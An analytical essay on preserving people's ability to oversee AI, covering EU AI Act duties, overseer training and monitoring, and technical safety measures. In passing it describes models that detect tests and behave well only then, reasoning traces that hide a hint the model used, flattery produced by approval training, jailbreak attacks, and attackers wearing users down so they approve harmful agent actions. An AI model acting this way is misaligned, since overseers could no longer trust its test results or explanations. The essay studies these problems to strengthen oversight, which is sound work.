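Two articles of the EU's AI Act concern the abilities of people who work with AI. Article 4 is about *AI literacy*, roughly the skills and understanding people need to use AI systems in an informed way. It applies to developers and deployers at every level of risk. The original text required them to do their best to ensure sufficient AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI systems for them.

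The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as a binding "obligation of means", a duty to make an effort without guaranteeing the result. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the measures must still consider people's technical knowledge and experience. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that employers need not guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level.

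The hospital could therefore meet Article 4 with a suitable course on how chatbots go wrong. The course would help a pharmacist who doesn't know what kinds of error to expect more than one who knows but has stopped reading closely. Buçinca and colleagues report that in medical diagnosis, intervening while people are making a decision has raised accuracy more than teaching them about their biases beforehand.

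Article 26 is stricter but applies only to high-risk systems. It requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An employer that appoints someone without the necessary competence has broken the rule even if it offered her a course. Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, Article 26 will not apply before December 2027.

Together with Article 14, on the design of high-risk systems, Articles 4 and 26 cover knowledge and authority fairly well but are much weaker on the rest of oversight ability. Neither Article 4 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time per case, limits how many cases a person may review, or separates reviewers from those who profit from approval. Neither requires overseers to work regularly without AI or to be tested on how many errors they catch. "Support" in Article 26 could be read to include enough time,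 but an employer can also read it to mean only technical help.

The gap matters most after the appointment, when an overseer's competence may decline. The duty to have competent overseers presumably continues, but without a test the hospital would have no reason to think it was in breach.

### Guardrails for human decisions

In *Guardrails* (2024), Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger use "guardrail" for the norms, laws and other social structures that guide people's decisions. A guardrail in this sense leaves the choice with the person. This meaning fits the measures in this section better than it fits software filters. Fuxreiter's *Book review* (2024) stresses that the book's guardrails are guiding boundaries and not walls, and that they can't make decisions for anyone.

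According to the reviews, guardrails should empower individuals, including by giving them more options. They should help people and societies learn, and adapt when circumstances change unexpectedly. Designers should show self-restraint and steer no more of people's lives than they need to. Technical tools can help with this but should not replace social institutions such as law.

These principles lead Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger to reject the popular use of AI to remove false information automatically. It would spare people the work of judging that information, but they argue that it would leave society less adaptable and resilient. In their view, AI works well mainly where the future resembles the past. The book's publisher, Princeton University Press, says the book argues against the notion that "technology should step in where our own decision making fails".

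These measures act on the people overseeing a machine rather than on the machine itself. A runtime check on the hospital's chatbot changes which answers it can give, whereas a rule that the pharmacist must record her own view first changes how she reaches a decision. The two kinds of guardrail can also conflict, since a filter that removed nearly all wrong answers would protect patients but leave the pharmacist with almost no practice at spotting them.

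In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew received contradictory instructions from an air traffic controller and the automatic collision warning system. The crew followed the controller, but the warning system's instruction was correct. Berkey reports that Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger nevertheless use the case in their book to argue against blindly accepting a computer's decisions. The case seems a better argument for a clear rule on which instruction takes priority. Such a rule would be a social guardrail by their definition, even though it would require pilots to follow the warning system.

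Their account also covers more than protective measures. A speed limit, for example, guides human decisions but does not preserve anyone's ability to judge AI. The principles are too general to settle a particular design. The 30-second wait in the carbohydrate experiment respects people's freedom to choose, but a pharmacist might reasonably complain that making her wait before every answer shows little self-restraint. Berkey notes that the book does not provide "the ultimate answer" and expects solutions that are more social than technical.

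### Cost, surveillance and targets

Most of these measures reduce the savings that led the hospital to buy the chatbot. If typing her own answer first takes a pharmacist half a minute, checking 90 transcripts a day adds 45 minutes to her work. If ten pharmacists each spend one morning a week without the chatbot, the hospital goes without its help for ten mornings of work. An employer could reasonably ask whether spending the same money on a second chatbot to check the first would prevent more harm.

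Whether these measures are worthwhile depends on how often they catch errors that nothing else would, which hardly anyone has measured. They are easier to justify when a hospital doesn't apply every measure to every case. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. But to identify those cases, the hospital would need to predict reliably when the AI and the reviewer will both be wrong.

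Monitoring raises a different objection because it is workplace surveillance. Records of how long a pharmacist reads, how often she disagrees and which planted errors she misses would help the hospital schedule breaks, but a manager could also use them to decide whom to dismiss. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave how best to handle it to further work. A hospital could report results only for whole teams, or give individual scores to the pharmacist alone. Both would protect staff, but team results would hide a pharmacist whose catch rate had collapsed, and with private scores the hospital would have to rely on her to act on the problem.

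Some proposals would use an AI "guardian agent" to look for signs that a human reviewer has stopped paying attention and alert her. The EU's AI Act classes certain systems that monitor workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, so an employer in the EU might have to appoint a competent person to oversee the agent as well.

A measure can also stop being a good one when people have to meet it, a problem known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. If the hospital required at least a minute per transcript, a tired pharmacist could leave one open for a minute without reading it. If it rewarded disagreement with the chatbot, she could reject a few good answers each day. If it gave her a box for recording her own view, she could type "agree" every time.

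Planted errors are harder to cheat on, since the reviewer has to find them. But colleagues may warn each other, or learn to recognize the invented patients by their oddly tidy spelling. The hospital would have to keep writing new errors that resemble the chatbot's current mistakes. It would also do better to attach no bonus or penalty to the score, so that pharmacists have little reason to hunt for planted errors and neglect the real ones.

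## How protective frameworks differ from technical safety measures

Most AI safety research tests or changes the AI system, whereas a hospital that plants wrong answers among a pharmacist's transcripts is testing the pharmacist. A *technical safety measure* acts on the AI system itself, in training, testing or use, to make its behaviour safer. The filters on the hospital's chatbot are one example, and the developer will have used several other measures before the hospital bought the product.

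Two surveys describe the main technical safety measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on how well they work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, sets out what researchers should work on next.

### From training to supervision

*Alignment* means making an AI system behave as people intend. The word can also refer to the system's goals and values, but researchers mostly work on behaviour because they can't tell whether today's systems have coherent goals. The usual method, training on human feedback, is effective, but too much optimisation for approval can produce a model that gives its raters flattering or misleading answers.

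*Robustness* means that a system keeps behaving as intended when its inputs are unfamiliar or hostile. Developers collect attacks, such as harmful requests written in Morse code, and train the model to refuse them. Attackers then look for new ones. In one competition, they found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI products. Still, developers' efforts have made such attacks take much more work.

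*Evaluation* measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Developers use standard sets of tasks and also have people or programs attack the model to find its weaknesses. Casper and Mindermann warn that models can now often detect when someone is testing them, which makes good results less trustworthy.

*Interpretability* research examines the computation inside a model, for example to find the internal pattern that corresponds to deception. Some developers already use it alongside other tests, but it is unclear how much it adds to simpler methods.

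*Monitoring* software can track a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning trace or internal computation while the system is running. A runtime check is a monitor that can also block or change something. Reasoning traces can mislead a monitor. In experiments, models justified an answer with a logical argument when they had relied on a hint, such as the correct option always being "B".

*Scalable oversight* uses AI to help supervise AI systems that people can't check unaided. In one version, two capable systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides between them. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, but nobody has verified that the overseeing systems are aligned.

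### A guardrail that predicts but does not act

Casper and Mindermann use "guardrail" loosely, both for the safeguards that the 60,000 attacks got past and for the many measures that can make agents safer in design, testing and use. They also use it more narrowly, for a second AI system that checks what an agent is about to do. Their example is the Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and a dozen colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

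The proposal starts from the problem that nobody knows how to give an agent goals that rule out unwanted behaviour. A guard that is also an agent could therefore behave in unwanted ways too. Bengio's team wants a guard without goals, trained to explain what it observes, not to please or imitate people. One part of the system would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is.

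As a guardrail, it would work in three steps:

1. An agent proposes an action but can't yet carry it out.
2. The Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause various kinds of harm.
3. The system allows the action if the probability is below a limit that people have set, and blocks it otherwise.

The estimate takes account of every theory that fits the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is:

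P(harm if the agent acts) = sum over theories of P(theory) × P(harm if the agent acts and the theory is true)

Suppose the hospital asks an agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent proposes to cancel the appointment of everyone who ignored a text-message reminder. Perhaps these patients no longer want their appointments, in which case the risk of serious harm is 1 percent. Or perhaps many of them are elderly and ill and never saw the message, in which case it is 60 percent. If the harmless explanation is 90 percent likely, the overall risk is

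0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.069

or about 7 percent. A hospital with a limit of 5 percent would block the cancellations. A guard that considered only the likelier explanation would estimate the risk at 1 percent and let them through.

Predictions can also influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. To stop the Scientist AI from influencing events this way, its designers suggest asking it to predict what would happen in a world where it doesn't exist. They also argue that it would become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and a larger system would come closer to that solution.

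These are arguments for a research plan. The proposal's place in the Singapore Consensus adds little independent support, because Mindermann worked on both documents and Bengio sat on the steering committee for the later one. Even if a Scientist AI worked perfectly, people would still have to decide which harms count and how much risk to accept. The hospital would also need someone who could notice if the estimates were badly wrong, and a protective framework is meant to help people keep that ability.

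### Five points of comparison

| | Technical safety measure | Protective framework |
|---|---|---|
| What does it protect? | People whom the system's outputs or actions could harm | People's ability to notice and correct the system's mistakes |
| Where does it sit? | In the model or the software around it | In the overseers' training, schedules, roles and working tools |
| How fast does it fail? | Often at once, when an attack or an unusual input gets through | Usually over months or years, though attention can lapse within an hour |
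| What does failure look like? | A harmful output or action | Approvals that continue as before |
| What test would reveal it? | Attack the system and count the harmful results | Plant errors, or take the AI away, and measure what people can do |

A technical measure protects a patient on blood thinners directly, while a protective framework protects her through a pharmacist who can catch the chatbot's mistakes. The pharmacist's knowledge of drug interactions therefore makes her safer only when the chatbot is wrong. As a result, support for maintaining this knowledge is easy to cut in a year when nothing has gone wrong.

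How much work a measure takes also depends on where it is applied. A developer who fixes a fault in a model can fix it for every hospital that uses the model, but each hospital has to arrange its own staff's training, hours and incentives, and keep doing so as people leave.

The contrast in speed is less reliable, because technical safeguards can also weaken gradually. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. It concludes that ordinary variation in daily work can slowly make safeguards less well calibrated and less independent of one another. One hazard it lists is a safeguard that no longer matches the abilities of the model it guards. The company is a composite based on public documents,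 so the analysis shows how such a decline could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

Technical failures are not always visible to developers. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass its evaluation. Hospitals have a similar problem when pharmacists learn to recognise the transcripts planted to test them. Testers in both settings need cases that look exactly like ordinary work.

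### One device, two tests

Some devices fit both columns of the table.

An *approval prompt* is software that holds an agent's action until a person agrees to it. An engineer would ask how many harmful actions get through, and might improve the result by replacing the person with an automated check, as Anthropic did for most prompts in Claude Code. Someone concerned with people's ability to oversee the agent would ask whether they still read the prompts. The Singapore Consensus's companion report on AI agents cites work by Google DeepMind researchers who expect attackers to get harmful actions approved by wearing users down with requests or showing them a harmless-looking summary. The prompt would then appear on time and record a valid approval, but the harmful action, such as sending a patient's data outside the hospital, would still go ahead.

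A *stop button* works technically if it halts the agent and the agent can't disable it. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority therefore recommends running such switches on infrastructure separate from the agent. Newer designs also let operators slow an agent down, isolate it or undo a group of its actions. These controls don't help if the night pharmacist doesn't recognise a reason to use them, or expects to be blamed for leaving patients without a service. An engineer can test the button by pressing it, but to test the pharmacist's response, the hospital would have to stage a fault without warning and time her reaction. Carlucci and colleagues also question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay can keep up with fast agents.

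An *explanation of the model's reasoning* can be false. Researchers can detect this by planting a hint and checking whether the explanation mentions it, as in the experiments where models used a hint without saying so. Even a true explanation can make oversight worse if it reads so well that the pharmacist stops checking the answer. The hospital could test this by giving some pharmacists the chatbot's answers with explanations and others the answers alone, then comparing how many errors each group catches. The result may depend as much on the readers as on the text, because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may not make sense to a pharmacist.

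The *warden* that warned people about manipulative advisers is built like a monitor, and it worked well as one because far fewer people chose the option the manipulative AI promoted. Whether it also protects people's judgement depends on how well they choose once it is gone. Its warnings may teach some people to recognise a hidden sales pitch and others only to wait for a warning. A researcher could tell these effects apart by removing the warden after a few weeks and exposing its users to a new adviser.

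A tutor that withholds answers so that students learn can use the same software as an output filter. It would score badly by the usual measures for filters, because the answers it blocks are correct and harmless, which makes every block a false alarm. Blocking them makes sense only as a way to preserve learning. Researchers who compared an ordinary maths tutor with one that gave hints judged both by an exam that students took without AI.

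Whether a measure counts as a protective framework or a technical safety measure therefore depends on the purpose by which people judge it. Some measures have only one sensible purpose. For example, removing information about dangerous pathogens from a model's training data doesn't help an overseer's skill, and a compulsory break for the overseer doesn't change the model. An approval prompt has two purposes, and a company could achieve one without the other.

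A weakness of this approach is that a company could claim any filter "supports human judgement", and nobody could disprove it by inspecting the filter. The way to check the claim is to ask what the company has tested. If it has only counted blocked outputs, it has evidence that the filter blocks outputs, but none about the judgement of the people who work alongside it.

### A line that many researchers don't draw

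The distinction between protective frameworks and technical safety measures is not standard. Many engineers use "guardrail" only for technical checks, so they wouldn't call a pharmacist's rota a guardrail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a "human in the loop" as a technical safeguard, alongside content filters and sandboxes. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus similarly includes human oversight among ten principles for managing agents, along with limited permissions and traceable identities.

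The aims overlap as well. Interpretability researchers want people to understand what a model is doing, and scalable oversight is meant to keep people in charge of systems they couldn't otherwise supervise. Both act on machines, or build new ones, to support human oversight. Carlucci and colleagues go further and analyse the developers, the monitoring software, the company's policies and the agent as one system, on the grounds that dangers can arise from how the parts interact even when no part fails.

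The distinction matters in practice because human reviewers need a different kind of test from technical safeguards, which is easy to forget when a survey lists them together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts how often attacks with malicious instructions succeed against particular models. Its entry on human reviewers mentions automation bias and the limited speed of human decisions, but gives no comparable figure for how often reviewers fail.

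The same report discusses the loss of skill separately from its safeguards, as a risk to human autonomy. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, its example is a study in which clinicians detected fewer tumours after several months of AI-assisted colonoscopy, probably the disputed Polish study. The list of safeguards includes human reviewers but does not indicate that using the AI might change how well they do their job.

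### What AI companies ask of their own overseers

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. These frameworks could set a standard for the people who make such decisions, as Article 26 of the EU's AI Act does for those who oversee high-risk systems.

There is little public sign that AI developers' frameworks include rules about people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares the frameworks of 12 developers, and its entries deal with the abilities of models and the safeguards each level of risk requires. Nvidia's entry comes closest, requiring approval from a business unit leader for a model with a high risk score and from an independent committee for one with the highest score. It specifies the approvers' rank and independence but not what they have to know. The comparison is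 weak evidence, however, because it summarises long documents and includes versions that companies have since replaced.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from more recent material, including a 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and published risk reports. They found that the public documents named nobody responsible for four duties: setting the policy on who has access to what, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The documents named someone with the power to widen a model's use temporarily, but nobody with the power to narrow it.

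The companies may well have people in these positions without saying so, but a framework can hardly set a standard of competence for a post it doesn't mention. The analysis was about whether owners were missing, not whether they were qualified, so it doesn't show whether any 2026 framework sets such a standard for other staff, such as those who review what agents do.

### Will better AI make human skill unnecessary?

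If technical safety measures became good enough, there might be no reason to protect oversight ability at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. People's ability to oversee AI is valuable because they can catch its mistakes.
2. Better alignment will leave fewer mistakes to catch, and AI overseers will catch the remaining ones more reliably than people can.
3. Human reviewers will then add cost, delay and errors of their own, but no safety.
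4. Money spent on preserving their skills would therefore do more good if developers spent it on alignment.

The argument is already somewhat persuasive for particular tasks. In the trial of AI as a first or second opinion, the AI alone scored slightly higher than the clinicians who used it. A hospital that repeatedly saw such results with its own patients could reasonably argue for letting the AI handle some questions without review.

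Mitchell and colleagues reply that the argument relies on advances not yet demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require human oversight now. They add that a flawless agent is unrealistic because agents have to adapt to users whose needs can conflict. An answer that one patient finds suitably cautious may seem useless to another. This is a good reply for now, but it doesn't show that human skill will always be necessary.

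AI overseers also need to be checked. If a hospital uses one AI system to supervise another, it has to trust the supervisor, and adding a third system to check the supervisor creates the same problem again. Casper and Mindermann warn that developers who hand oversight to AI could come to understand less about how their own risk management works, and call this a key risk factor for losing control. They also caution against "safetywashing", which here means using safety to justify work that has no net safety benefit. A method that lets weaker systems supervise stronger ones could also help companies build systems that no person can reliably monitor.

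Alignment training depends on people who can recognize a good answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user asking whether the blood thinner warfarin would be appropriate for a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. Warfarin could prevent a stroke or cause internal bleeding, and even an experienced doctor would need time to judge the model's answer. If doctors lost the knowledge needed to judge such answers, their ratings would be less useful for training the model.

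A defender of the argument could answer that people can judge advice by its results instead of relying on experts. Anyone can check whether yesterday's forecast of rain was right without understanding meteorology. A hospital could likewise compare the number of strokes and bleeds among thousands of patients who followed the AI's advice and thousands who followed a doctor's. This works where outcomes are clear, arrive soon and happen often enough to count, but it works badly for rare conditions, harms that take ten years to appear, and choices that depend on what a patient values. Somebody also has to design the comparison and notice if the two groups of patients were different to begin with.

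The argument is therefore stronger against routine review than against expertise itself. Better AI could reduce the number of pharmacists needed to check individual answers, but those who remain would need to know enough to test the system and decide when to trust it. It is also safer for a hospital to stop training pharmacists too late than too early. Training them for five years longer than necessary wastes money, but a hospital that stops five years too early can't correct the mistake quickly, because new pharmacists take years to train and few people may be left to teach them.

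### Do technical checks make people careless?

The opposite worry is that technical measures undermine protective ones. A pharmacist who knows that a filter has screened the chatbot's answers may read them less carefully. Some errors that the filter misses, and that she would once have caught, would then reach patients.

Older research on automation supports part of this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which people cross-checked less when automation was present and followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. These findings concern automation that helps with the task or gives advice, so a filter that silently removes bad answers might affect people differently.

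Evidence about how people supervise AI agents is mixed. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus describes data from Anthropic in which experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupted them more often. This suggests that these users change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. However, they may interrupt more because they are watching closely, or because they let the agent get further into trouble before they look.

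To test the worry, the hospital could give all its pharmacists the same transcripts with planted errors and tell half of them that a filter had already screened the text. If that half caught fewer errors, the belief that a filter was present would be the cause.

The filter may still reduce errors if the pharmacist becomes less vigilant. If the filter alone catches at least as large a share of errors as she used to catch, the total number that get through can't rise, even if she stops checking. But more errors of the kinds the filter wasn't designed to find could still get through.

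Suppose the chatbot makes 100 errors about drug interactions listed in the hospital's database and 20 errors about doses for patients with kidney disease. The pharmacist catches 80 percent of both kinds. The hospital then adds a filter that catches 95 percent of the interaction errors and none of the dose errors. Reassured by the filter, the pharmacist catches only 40 percent of the remaining errors.

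| Errors that reach patients | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 20 | 3 |
| Doses in kidney disease | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 24 | 15 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern would appear whenever a check covers only some errors but makes people less careful about all of them. The hospital would have fewer errors overall, but patients with kidney disease would be three times as likely to receive a wrong dose. Whether the filter made patients safer would depend on how dangerous the dose errors were.

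Automated checks can also help people focus their attention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that these checks, along with limited permissions, can keep an AI system's activity within what people are able to assess and direct reviewers to the decisions with the greatest potential impact. On this view, a pharmacist who no longer has to look up every listed drug interaction has more time to check a patient's kidney function. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that the pharmacist knows which checks the software leaves to her.

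*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests varying the form of supervision with the stakes. People would approve individual decisions above a certain value or where vulnerable patients are involved, watch for exceptions elsewhere, and review overall performance before allowing a system into use. Watching for exceptions is the form most likely to create false security, because people become less vigilant when little happens. For the hospital, the easiest precaution may be to change what the filter displays. Instead of a green tick beside an answer, which encourages the pharmacist to move on, it could display "checked for listed interactions, not for kidney function" so that she knows what she still needs to check.
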